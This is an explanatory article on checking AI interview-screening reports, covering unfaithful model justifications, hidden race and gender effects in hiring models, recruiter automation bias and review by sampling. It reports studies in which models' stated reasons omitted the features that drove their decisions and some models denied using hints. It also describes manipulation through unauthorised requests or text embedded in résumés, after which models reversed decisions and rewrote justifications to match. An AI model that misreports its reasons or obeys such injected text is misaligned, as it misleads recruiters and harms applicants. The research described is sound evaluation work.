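Suppose the report gives Rosa a total of 3.8, with 4 for solving the problem, 4 for calmness and 3 for clarity. Under calmness, it quotes her: "I let him finish, repeated the problem back to him." It then gives a short justification: "Rosa showed strong composure and resolved the complaint the same day. Her explanation would benefit from more structure."

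### What a recruiter can check

| Part of the report | What the recruiter can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Whether the ratings and weights add up to it | Whether the system really calculated it that way |
| Ratings by criterion | Whether the answer fits the rubric's description of the level | Why the model chose this level over the next one |
| Quoted evidence | Whether Rosa said it, and what she said before and after | Whether the quotation affected the rating |
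| Written justification | Whether its factual claims match the transcript | Whether those facts were the reasons for the score |

The total is the easiest part to check. Rosa's 3.8 is the weighted average of her three ratings, using the employer's weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. If the totals in 20 reports all match this calculation, ordinary software is probably computing them. If they are often a few tenths off, the model may be writing the total itself, and something besides the three ratings may be affecting it.

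The ratings are harder to check because Rosa's rubric describes only a 1 and a 5. A recruiter can see that her answer is far from a 1, but has no written standard for telling a 3 from a 4.

A recruiter can find a quotation by searching the transcript, but an accurate quotation may still mislead. Suppose Rosa also said that she nearly hung up on the customer. The report would have left out the most important evidence about her calmness, and a recruiter would discover this only by reading the rest of the transcript. Recruiters at micro1 typically didn't open the transcripts.

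The recruiter can confirm the fact in the justification that reads "the same day." But the recruiter can't tell from the transcript whether the comment about structure was the reason for the 3, even though it sounds like it.

### Plausible reasons and actual reasons

A justification is consistent if it matches the transcript and the score, and faithful if it names the features that affected the score. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, calls explanations "rationalized" when they persuade people but cite features that didn't cause the decision.

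A language model writes a justification as it writes any other text, by choosing words that fit what came before, so the justification can be plausible and wrong. Nothing in that process ensures that the justification identifies which parts of Rosa's answer raised or lowered her score. If the model gives the score first, the reasons that follow can't have affected it. If the model writes the reasons first, they can influence the score, but a feature such as a name can still affect both without being mentioned in the reasons.

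In one example from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet to screen applicants for an IT job at Meta and told it that more than 200 people usually apply for 20 interviews. They gave the model the same résumé under two names, Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him). It accepted Williams and rejected Baker.

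The model's outputs for Williams and Baker both listed about 20 years of IT experience, an engineering degree and experience supervising people. Both also listed the same two concerns, a military or government background and an unpolished résumé. The conclusion was that Williams's core skills would transfer to a private company, but that the same background and format might keep Baker out of the top group.

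A recruiter who compared either explanation with the résumé would find that the two broadly matched and that the decision followed from the explanation. But the military background can't have separated the two applicants, because both had it.

This pair alone doesn't prove that the name caused the difference. Chance could also have caused it, so researchers need many pairs to show an effect of names.

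### Decisions that changed with a name

Karvonen and Marks varied the names and pronouns on 111 real IT résumés. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With little other context, the warnings kept the gaps between groups close to zero. When the researchers added details about Meta, including a description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. Across all the settings and models, gaps by race or gender reached 12 points, always in favour of Black or female applicants.

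The researchers then searched the models' written reasons for race and gender, using keywords and a second reading by GPT-4o, and found no mention of either. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a setting where it accepted Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. In the 63 résumés where the decision had flipped, the reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. Some of those flips were probably chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap. The warnings against discrimination may also have made the models less likely to write about race, even when it affected their decisions.

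Researchers had already found the same problem outside hiring. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models questions with added text that hinted at a particular answer. According to the summary in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the hints shifted the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention the hints. The summary also describes later tests in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, denied seeing a hint they had used.

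*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a task closer to scoring, choosing the better of two answers. The researchers attached false labels to the answers, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. On factual questions, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's rate of picking the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned them 57% of the time, but its rate still shifted by 32 points.

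In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the closest follow-up to Karvonen and Marks, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of résumés. They had a language model suggest features that might affect decisions and write versions of each application with and without them. They then looked for features that changed decisions significantly but appeared as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

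All seven models had at least one such hidden influence in hiring. Five favoured women and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans, by about 3 to 5 points. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. About a third of the effects across the study's hiring, loan and university admission tasks have 95% intervals that include zero, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

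The models' explanations did mention many other features that affected their decisions, such as international experience and how near the applicant lived. A written explanation can therefore identify some influences correctly and still omit others. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations mentioned race unusually often. One race-related feature appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary replies, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But in the loan task, Grok's replies sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant, so a mention doesn't prove that a feature affected the decision.

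All seven models date from 2025. Gao and colleagues tested models from 2026, including GPT-5.4-mini, which showed no gap by race or gender. But they allowed only one-word answers, so their results can't show whether newer models give more faithful reasons. A model with smaller gaps has less to leave out of its explanation, but it may still omit other signals.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming every hint that influenced it. This is a fair objection, since no recruiter would list every small influence on a decision either. A report that correctly gave Rosa's offer of a replacement as the main reason for her 4 would still be useful if it left out a tiny effect of her wording. But a tiny effect can decide the outcome for someone near the cutoff, and the recruiter can't tell from the justification which applicants it affected.

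Asking for a justification can also change the decision. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, asking for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants. By contrast, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that asking for explanations may increase bias. They tested 18 models on anonymised résumés from Singapore that still hinted at ethnicity and gender through details such as languages and hobbies. An employer that turns on written justifications should therefore test the screener again.

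### When the decision changes but the evidence doesn't

Roy and colleagues tested whether models' reasons stayed consistent when someone tried to manipulate the decision. The request to shortlist or reject an applicant came either from an employee without the necessary permission or from text inside the résumé. In 2,191 cases where the request went against the model's original decision, they compared the new assessment with the model's ordinary assessment of the same résumé.

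| Model | New problems when the decision reversed | New problems when it stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 42 of 42 | 5 of 491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 of 24 | 3 of 606 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 19 of 19 | 0 of 392 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 609 |
| Total | 93 of 93 | 8 of 2,098 |

In one example, a model that had rejected an applicant for lacking a requirement changed "not met" to "met", rewrote its explanation and shortlisted the applicant. The new explanation matched the new decision, so a recruiter would have to check the résumé for the qualification. In another example, the model marked a requirement as not met although its evidence still showed that the applicant met it. A careful reader could notice that contradiction from the report alone.

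The 93 out of 93 result isn't very surprising. The résumé hadn't changed, so if the original decision was right, accurate reasons could hardly support the opposite one. The 0.4% of cases in which the decision held but the justification developed a new problem are more informative. That rate is low, but it excludes errors already in the ordinary assessment. For instance, MiniMax had overlooked most of the missing qualifications in the separate rubric test.

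Roy and colleagues tested consistency, and they say their results don't show whether the explanations reflect how the models reached their decisions. They recommend keeping evidence, ratings and authorised exceptions separate in the record. Otherwise a recruiter can't tell whether an applicant met a requirement or a manager waived it.

### Does scoring each criterion separately solve the problem?

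A vendor might reply that a good report rates each criterion separately and quotes the candidate's answer each time, rather than depending on one general justification. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues more generally that evaluations are easier to interpret and harder to distort when rubrics set out explicit criteria that people can verify one by one.

Requiring a quotation for every criterion helps because a recruiter can search the interview transcript for each quotation and find any that the model invented. The recruiter can also see which criteria lack evidence. The interviewer never asked Tom about an angry customer, so his report should have no quotation under calmness. A recruiter could easily miss that gap in a general summary of his interview.

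Separate ratings also show where a model is weak, which one overall score can hide. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment, not about hiring, in which a model caught 70% of cases of brevity but only 14% of cases of verbosity.

But the three ratings may not be independent. People who rate others tend to let one good or bad impression affect their other ratings, which psychologists call the halo effect. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has models judge one criterion at a time in its main tests, instead of the whole rubric at once. The score report doesn't show which method the vendor uses, so it's worth asking.

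In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for a similar effect inside 25 small open-weight models that scored essays from a Taiwanese English test. They compared the models' internal activity on good essays with their activity on versions that another model had made worse in one respect, such as grammar. The difference was a "direction" for that criterion, a pattern of activity that they could strengthen artificially, a technique called steering, to see whether the score rose.

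For the longer essays, the models had partly separate directions for different criteria. But when an essay had bad grammar, strengthening the grammar direction raised the score only about 2% more than strengthening an unrelated one, such as vocabulary. The researchers could reliably test ten comparisons, and none showed a detectable advantage for the matching criterion. The directions seemed to affect the score mostly through one shared influence.

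These models lacked the training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, and the largest had about 10 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. A commercial screener may separate its criteria better. But the result held even for the seven models whose scores agreed best with human raters, so good agreement with recruiters wouldn't rule out the problem.

A halo effect could lead the system to reject Rosa. Suppose a muddled version of her answer contains the same evidence of calmness. Her clarity rating should fall from 3 to 2, lowering her total from 3.8 to 3.6, still above the cutoff of 3.5. If the muddle also lowers her calmness rating from 4 to 3, her total falls to 3.2 and the system rejects her. The report would still list three separate ratings, perhaps with an accurate quotation beside each. A recruiter can check for a halo effect in a paired test by comparing the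 ratings for every criterion, including those that shouldn't change.

Quotations also don't show why an answer earned a 3 rather than a 4. Rosa's sentence about letting the customer finish supports either rating equally well. More detailed descriptions of each rating would narrow the choice. For example, the rubric could require applicants to describe staying polite for a 3 and calming the customer down for a 4. The recruiter could then check whether the answer fits the description for its rating, but still couldn't tell what caused the chatbot to give that rating.

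Even if the ratings are accurate, the report may not show how the system combines them. It might list ratings for three criteria but leave out a penalty for short interviews or a rule that rejects anyone with a 2. The recruiter should ask the vendor for the complete formula, including any minimum ratings, and check that it reproduces the scores in a few reports.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes get past a model's written reasons by studying its internal activity. Karvonen and Marks used this to reduce the racial and gender gaps in four open-weight models. They calculated a model's average internal activity for text about Black and White people, and did the same for men and women. The difference between two averages gave them a direction, as in the essay study. While the model read a résumé, they changed its activity at every layer:

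new activity = old activity − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

This edit moves every applicant to the midpoint between the two groups on that direction and leaves the rest of the model's internal activity unchanged. The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. This is better evidence that race affected the decisions than a written explanation would be, because changing the internal signal changed the outcome.

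The change can have side effects. In a realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B accepted 67.0% of applicants, up from 53.5%, while Mistral Small 24B accepted 32.9%, down from 39.7%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to correcting the bias, but an employer would still have to recheck its cutoff. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Different methods for looking inside a model can disagree. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used steering to show that information about race affected credit decisions. But a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, found no feature for race. The information may have been spread over many features, or the tool may have been too coarse. A vendor's claim that it found no sign of race inside its model is therefore weak evidence unless the decisions have also been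 tested.

These methods require access to the model's internal activity, so employers generally can't use them on a vendor's screener. A vendor that rents a closed model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic normally receives only the output, so it can't use them either. A vendor that runs an open-weight model could use them, and an employer could ask it for the results.

Some methods need only the decisions a model has already made. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) uses them to estimate how important each word in a résumé was to the result. It found that race, gender and political orientation had negligible effects on GPT-3's résumé decisions, in line with an earlier study. An employer could try something similar on stored transcripts, but, as with any analysis of past scores, the effects of words that often occur together would be hard to separate.

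The recruiter can check more directly by treating the justification as a guess and testing it. Such a guess can be right. In the factorial test by Hoffmann and colleagues, the model's remark about low rates did point to a real signal. Rosa's report suggests that she lost points for poor structure. To test this, the recruiter can put the same facts in a clearer order, rescore both versions several times and compare the clarity ratings. If the new version still gets a 3, structure probably wasn't the reason. The recruiter can also delete the sentence quoted under calmness, along with any repetition of it, and rescore the answer. If the calmness rating stays at 4, that sentence probably wasn't the reason for it.

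## Do recruiters notice and correct wrong scores?

Vendors such as HireVue offer the reassurance that recruiters can overrule the screener, but this helps Rosa only if the recruiter notices that her score is wrong. People who work with AI recommendations follow many bad ones and overrule many good ones. The evidence comes from résumés and hiring tests, not from scored interview answers, which usually take longer to check.

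### Two ways to miss a mistake

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when their own reading of the evidence would not support it. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation. The screener might give Tom a 4.2 for a tidy answer that contains no evidence of calmness, and the recruiter might invite him anyway. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the screener gives Rosa a 3.4 when her answers deserve a 3.8, she falls below the cutoff and the recruiter may never open her report.

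The recruiter will probably find out about Tom at the next interview, which costs an hour. Nobody is likely to find out about Rosa.

Good applicants who are wrongly rejected can easily outnumber the mistakes a recruiter sees, because most applicants are rejected. Suppose 400 people apply to the appliance shop and the screener passes 40. Ten of those 40 are too weak for the job, and 20 of the 360 it rejected would have been good. A recruiter who reads all 40 reports carefully can catch at most ten of the 30 mistakes. Because those ten all favoured applicants, the recruiter might conclude that the screener is too lenient and raise the cutoff, which would shut out more people like Rosa.

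### Following a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct an AI that favours one racial group. Their 528 participants chose candidates for 16 jobs, half well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as usher. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check whether participants were paying attention.

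ChatGPT wrote the work histories. Forty other people rated them, and the researchers kept the four most evenly rated ones for each job. The candidates' names and their memberships in student and ethnic associations signalled their race. All the candidates were men.

The researchers simulated the AI, so they decided whom it recommended. Each participant first completed one scenario without recommendations, then three in random order with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The moderately biased recommendations either favoured White candidates at the rate three real language models had in a simulation, or reversed that preference. With severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

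Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of scenarios, although the AI never recommended him. The researchers dropped those scenarios and others affected by an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526. In these, every participant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often White candidates got two of the three places, as estimated by a statistical model.

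| AI's recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates favoured about three times in four | 75% | 70% |
| Non-White candidates favoured about three times in four | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices closely matched its rates. They measurably resisted only severe bias, and still followed it in 85% to 91% of scenarios. Compared with the unbiased conditions, the differences were statistically significant in five of eight comparisons for moderate bias and in all comparisons for severe bias.

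The 90% is the share of scenarios in which the favoured group got two of the three places, so the AI could shift only one. For well-paid jobs, recommending only White candidates raised their average from about 1.5 places to 1.9.

The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants who followed the AI never chose a clearly worse person, and it was reasonable to use its recommendation to break a tie. Each participant also saw only one severely biased scenario, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. The experiment therefore shows that people pass on an AI's bias when candidates are closely matched, as many are near a cutoff. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether participants would catch an obvious mistake.

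The experiment made correction easier than it is in practice, because participants saw every applicant's résumé. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 Resume Builder figure that 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

The participants were US residents who signed up through Prolific, a website for paid studies, not professional recruiters. They earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and their choices had no consequences. Recruiters might read more carefully if they have to justify a choice to a hiring manager, or less carefully if they have 200 résumés to get through.

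Neither hiring experience nor knowledge of AI in hiring helped explain participants' choices. But participants rated their own experience on a three-point scale, and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, so the result is weak evidence that professional recruiters would follow the AI as readily as the participants did.

A low opinion of the AI didn't reliably protect participants from its bias either. When it recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without AI. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people spot familiar biases more easily.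 An employer therefore shouldn't be too reassured by a recruiter who claims to pay little attention to the scores.

### Recruiters with their own search box

Working recruiters in Denmark did not simply follow their AI's recommendations. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contacts about 23. Since 2023, an AI has first shown the recruiter 100 recommended candidates. The recruiter can use or skip this list, and can search the database either way.

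The study measured gender balance by dividing the share of available women who made a list by the share of available men who did. If recruiters contact 4% of the women and 5% of the men, the ratio is 0.8, and equal shares give 1. The AI's top recommendations had an average ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the list and searched for themselves reached 0.81, and those who used the list and then searched reached 0.85. (The paper's text gives the gap between those last two as 0.063, but its own table implies 0.041.)

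Recruiters chose when to use the AI, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore come from differences between the vacancies. The ratio also compares women and men across the whole database rather than among people qualified for each job, so a month with many vacancies for electricians could lower it even if recruiters chose candidates the same way as before.

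Comparing the AI's list with the people recruiters chose is more informative, because both are for the same vacancies. For vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top recommendations, 0.79 among the people recruiters contacted from the list, and 0.88 among those they found by searching afterwards. So recruiters corrected some of the imbalance when they chose from the list and more when they looked beyond it.

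It's unclear how they did this, since Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted more varied shortlists, consciously or not. Perhaps the AI also ranked some women too low for reasons that had nothing to do with the job, and recruiters who read the CVs found them suitable. We can't tell from the study, because it measures balance rather than whether recruiters contacted the right people. Candidates on the more balanced lists replied positively at least as often.

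Jobindex's recruiters could use the search box to find people the AI had missed, which is probably an important difference from an ordinary AI screener. Rosa's recruiter may never look below the cutoff.

### Does a better AI make recruiters careless?

An accurate AI gives recruiters less reason to check its work. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turns this into a simple model. A recruiter gains 1 for a correct decision and can either trust the AI or pay a cost, C, to check the application and be certain of the answer. The recruiter checks only if

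C ≤ probability that the candidate is good ≤ 1 − C

Suppose a right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and checking always reveals the right answer but takes away 0.2 points. If the AI leaves the recruiter 75% sure that a candidate is good, checking is better, because 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 is more than 0.75. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 85% sure, trusting it is better, because 0.85 is more than 0.8. The recruiter with the better AI is then wrong 15% of the time, while the one with the weaker AI checks and is always right.

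To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, and paid them their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter chose whom to interview from 44 applicants for a software engineering job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew how well each applicant had scored.

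He randomly assigned the recruiters either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results cover the remaining 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below add his estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI.

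| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than everyone else. This is the clearest support for the idea that a better AI makes people less careful. But these recruiters didn't click on significantly more sections of the application, so they may have spent the extra time thinking rather than gathering information.

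The claim that they also made better decisions is less certain. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Dell'Acqua bases the conclusion on a second measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. On that measure, recruiters with the weaker AI did about 0.2 points better than those with the stronger one, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06).

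In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) objects that the instructions differed in more than the percentages. They described the stronger AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The wording alone might have made recruiters more careful. Collins expects the effects on time and effort to hold up if the experiment is repeated, but not those on accuracy.

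His other objection matters more to employers. The stronger AI was right 85% of the time, but recruiters using it were right 74% of the time, so they would have done better by never overruling it. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect AI rejected about 15% of its recommendations, despite having read that more than 99% were correct. In the model, a recruiter who checks always finds the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

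Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. This conclusion follows if the AI predicts exactly what the employer wants, as it did here. Rosa's employer wants someone who handles angry customers well, and nobody has shown that her screener predicts this correctly 85% of the time.

### Correcting the right scores

A useful reviewer overrules wrong recommendations and leaves right ones alone. Dell'Acqua's averages allow a rough estimate of how selective the recruiters with the 85% AI were. Let a be the number of right recommendations they accepted, out of every 100, and b the number of wrong ones they overrode. Then

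a + b = 74.4 (correct decisions)

a + (15 − b) = 73.9 (recommendations accepted)

which gives a ≈ 67 and b ≈ 8:

| | Recruiter accepts | Recruiter overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (85) | 67 correct decisions | 18 new mistakes |
| AI is wrong (15) | 7 mistakes get through | 8 mistakes corrected |

These recruiters caught about half of the AI's mistakes but made more than twice as many new ones as they fixed. An employer that counted only the 26 overrides might think the review was working well.

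The estimate is rough because the two averages come from separate regressions. The same calculation for the 75% AI implies that recruiters caught 24 of its 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe when they were right 72% of the time on their own.

Overruling a score can go wrong in real hiring too. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. (This is not the Hoffmann team that tested freelancers' profiles.) Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and reactions to work situations. An algorithm built on earlier workers' performance then rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

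The test contained useful information. After firms introduced it, new employees stayed about 25% longer in jobs where half of all workers who leave do so within 99 days. But managers often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available, or a red one when a green or yellow one was available. On average, they made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher, new employees stayed about 6% less time, or roughly six days less for someone who would otherwise have stayed 99. The test also lengthened stays less at workplaces that made more exceptions, by about 9% where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average, compared with about 26% where it was average.

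Managers may have made exceptions for good reasons that the test missed. If so, the people they hired as exceptions should have stayed longer than those they passed over. Hoffman and colleagues could check this because managers sometimes hired the passed-over applicants in a later month. Greens who were passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer than those yellows, though this estimate is imprecise. The evidence is stronger for reds hired as exceptions. Greens passed over for them stayed about 14% longer than the reds did, and yellows about 12% longer.

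Among about 62,000 workers whose output the firms measured, exceptions were not associated with noticeably higher output per hour. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that managers accepted shorter stays in return for better work.

The study wasn't an experiment, and its records don't show job offers, so a yellow hire may look like an exception when every green applicant had turned the job down. That explanation is less likely because the pattern held when the researchers considered only cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. They also caution that some managers have valuable private information, and that judgement may be worth more in complex jobs or in teams.

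Managers at these firms were overruling a test that had been shown to make hires stay in their jobs longer, but a recruiter who overrules an AI screener usually doesn't know whether its scores predict anything. The study supports asking recruiters to give specific reasons when they override a score, but gives little support for telling them to defer to a screener that nobody has validated.

### What makes people rely on an AI less, or more wisely?

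Telling recruiters how accurate an AI is probably affects how often they follow it. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters followed the AI 53%, 74% and 85% of the time as its stated accuracy increased. The practice round can't explain much of the gap between the two weaker AIs, because in eight applications the 75% accurate AI would make 2 mistakes on average and the 85% accurate AI would make 1.2. But recruiters also need to know which recommendations are likely to be wrong, and they can't learn that from an overall percentage. The recruiters in the experiment learned from their instructions only that the mistakes involved "close calls".

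Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations were more valuable when the task was difficult. Most of this research isn't about hiring. A screener's justification can fit a wrong score, so reading only the justification may make a recruiter more confident in the mistake. Recruiters are more likely to catch it if they use the justification to find the relevant part of the transcript.

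Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which employers often use in training on unconscious bias, before choosing candidates. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and differences in speed indicate how strongly they associate, say, White people with high status. Participants who took the test first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs, and about 13% less likely to favour Asian candidates for poorly paid ones.

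The 13% figure is less certain than it sounds. Taking the test first significantly changed the gap between well-paid and poorly paid jobs overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices, so perhaps any reminder about stereotypes would have had the same effect. Most importantly for automation bias, taking the test first had no statistically significant effect on how closely participants followed the AI, so it may have made their choices less stereotypical without making them less reliant on the AI.

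Noticing an AI's bias may help recruiters resist it. Wilson and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish candidates with the help of a biased AI. Participants relied on its recommendations less when they noticed the bias. A recruiter who reads one report at a time is unlikely to notice the bias, because a single low score looks like an ordinary judgement.

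An employer can also change the list of candidates that recruiters see. Kaya and Bogers summarise a 2019 study by Peng and colleagues in which people chose from AI-generated lists with a balanced number of men and women. Balancing the lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but not in others where people had strong preferences.

Another common suggestion is to have recruiters score an applicant before they see the AI's score, so that they can compare it with their own judgement. This seems sensible, but none of the hiring studies described here compares the two orders. Wilson's participants made their first choices without AI, but for a different set of candidates. At Jobindex, recruiters saw the AI's list first and still found a more balanced group when they then searched themselves. Seeing the AI's choices first therefore doesn't always sway recruiters, at least when they can keep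 searching.

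## How should review be organised so that errors surface?

A recruiter who works only from the screener's shortlist will never come across Rosa, so an employer that wants to find wrong rejections has to have a person review some of the rejected applications. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, heard from more than 30 employers that volunteered to discuss automated recruitment. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes how employers review scores in practice, but it is not an audit and doesn't measure how many rejections were wrong.

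Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked people for the next stage by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who was trained to review every score but concentrated on candidates marked green, might look at some marked amber, and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The same chapter cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

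Another employer used a chat-based screener with the same three colours. Officially, a red score didn't rule anyone out, but the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* reports that the employer didn't track how often a reviewer offered a job to someone with a red score. Counting these offers would take almost no effort. If there were none, a red score would be a rejection in practice.

Some applications above the pass mark also go unread. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives an example in which a tool rejects everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest. Managers interview those at the top and reject the others without considering every application. A check on rejections should cover both the applicants rejected by the tool and those rejected by managers.

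### What supports each step

A sensible review process has at least six parts besides the check on rejections. Most of them rest on reasoning more than on experiments.

| Step | What it is for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the criteria, weights and cutoff before interviews begin | Nobody can adjust them to fit the scores | Research supports planned, job-related questions; approval in advance is advice |
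| Rate a sample of transcripts before seeing the scores | The recruiter's judgement stays independent | Advice |
| Show ratings by criterion, with quotations | The recruiter can find the evidence quickly | Advice; a quotation may not be the reason for the rating |
| Send close cases to a person | Random variation doesn't decide them | Tests show that scores vary between runs; that a person decides better is an assumption |
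| Record overrides with reasons | The employer can check later who was right | Managers' exceptions can make hiring worse, so they need checking; that writing reasons improves them is an assumption |
| Give someone authority to suspend the screener | A known fault doesn't keep rejecting people | Advice |

Approving the criteria can't replace reading applications. The ICO points out that people configure these tools long before the tools score any applicant, so configuring them can't correct a mistake about Rosa. Roy and colleagues recommend a small pilot for each job before an employer relies on a cutoff. The appliance shop could have two recruiters rate 30 transcripts and check whether a cutoff of 3.5 separates the applicants they would pass from those they wouldn't.

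### Reading a sample of the rejections

Suppose the shop's parent company uses the screener to interview 2,200 applicants, and it passes 200 and rejects 2,000. Recruiters who read only the 200 passing interviews can see how many of those applicants are too weak, but not how many good applicants were rejected. Even an excellent shortlist could come from a screener that rejected 500 equally good people.

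To find out, the company draws 150 of the 2,000 rejections at random, and a recruiter rates the transcripts against the rubric without seeing any scores. If the recruiter would have passed six of them, the estimate is

6 / 150 = 4%, and 4% × 2,000 = 80 people

The 95% interval runs from 1.5% to 8.5%, or from about 30 to 170 people. This is the exact binomial interval, which suits small counts better than the usual formula based on the standard error. The range is wide, but even 30 is a lot compared with a shortlist of 200.

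If the recruiter would have passed none of the 150, the true share could still be above zero. The upper limit is the share p at which a sample of 150 would contain no wrong rejections only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 2%

That is at most about 40 people. When a sample contains no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. The appliance shop, with 360 rejections, could read 60 of them. If it found no mistakes, the upper limit would be about 5%, or 18 people.

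The sample has to be random. If the recruiter picks transcripts that look interesting, or takes the 150 highest scores below the cutoff, the 4% no longer applies to all 2,000. Mixing in 50 transcripts from people who passed also helps, because a recruiter who knows that the screener rejected everyone in the pile will expect weak answers and may judge good ones to be weak.

The recruiter makes mistakes too. A recruiter who wrongly approves 2% of weak answers would find about three "wrong rejections" in a sample of 150 rejections even if the screener had made none. A second recruiter should therefore rate the six apparent wrong rejections, mixed with other answers so that they can't tell which ones are in question. Even then, the review can only check whether the screener applied the rubric as recruiters would, because the sample doesn't show who would have been good at the job.

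### Letting a few rejected applicants through

The company can learn more by sending 40 randomly chosen rejected applicants to the next interview along with the people who passed the screening. The interviewers shouldn't know which applicants were rejected. If 10 of the 40 (25%) pass the interview, compared with 60% of the people above the cutoff, the screener is separating stronger interviewees from weaker ones. If 22 (55%) pass, the cutoff is rejecting many people whom the company's interviewers would have accepted.

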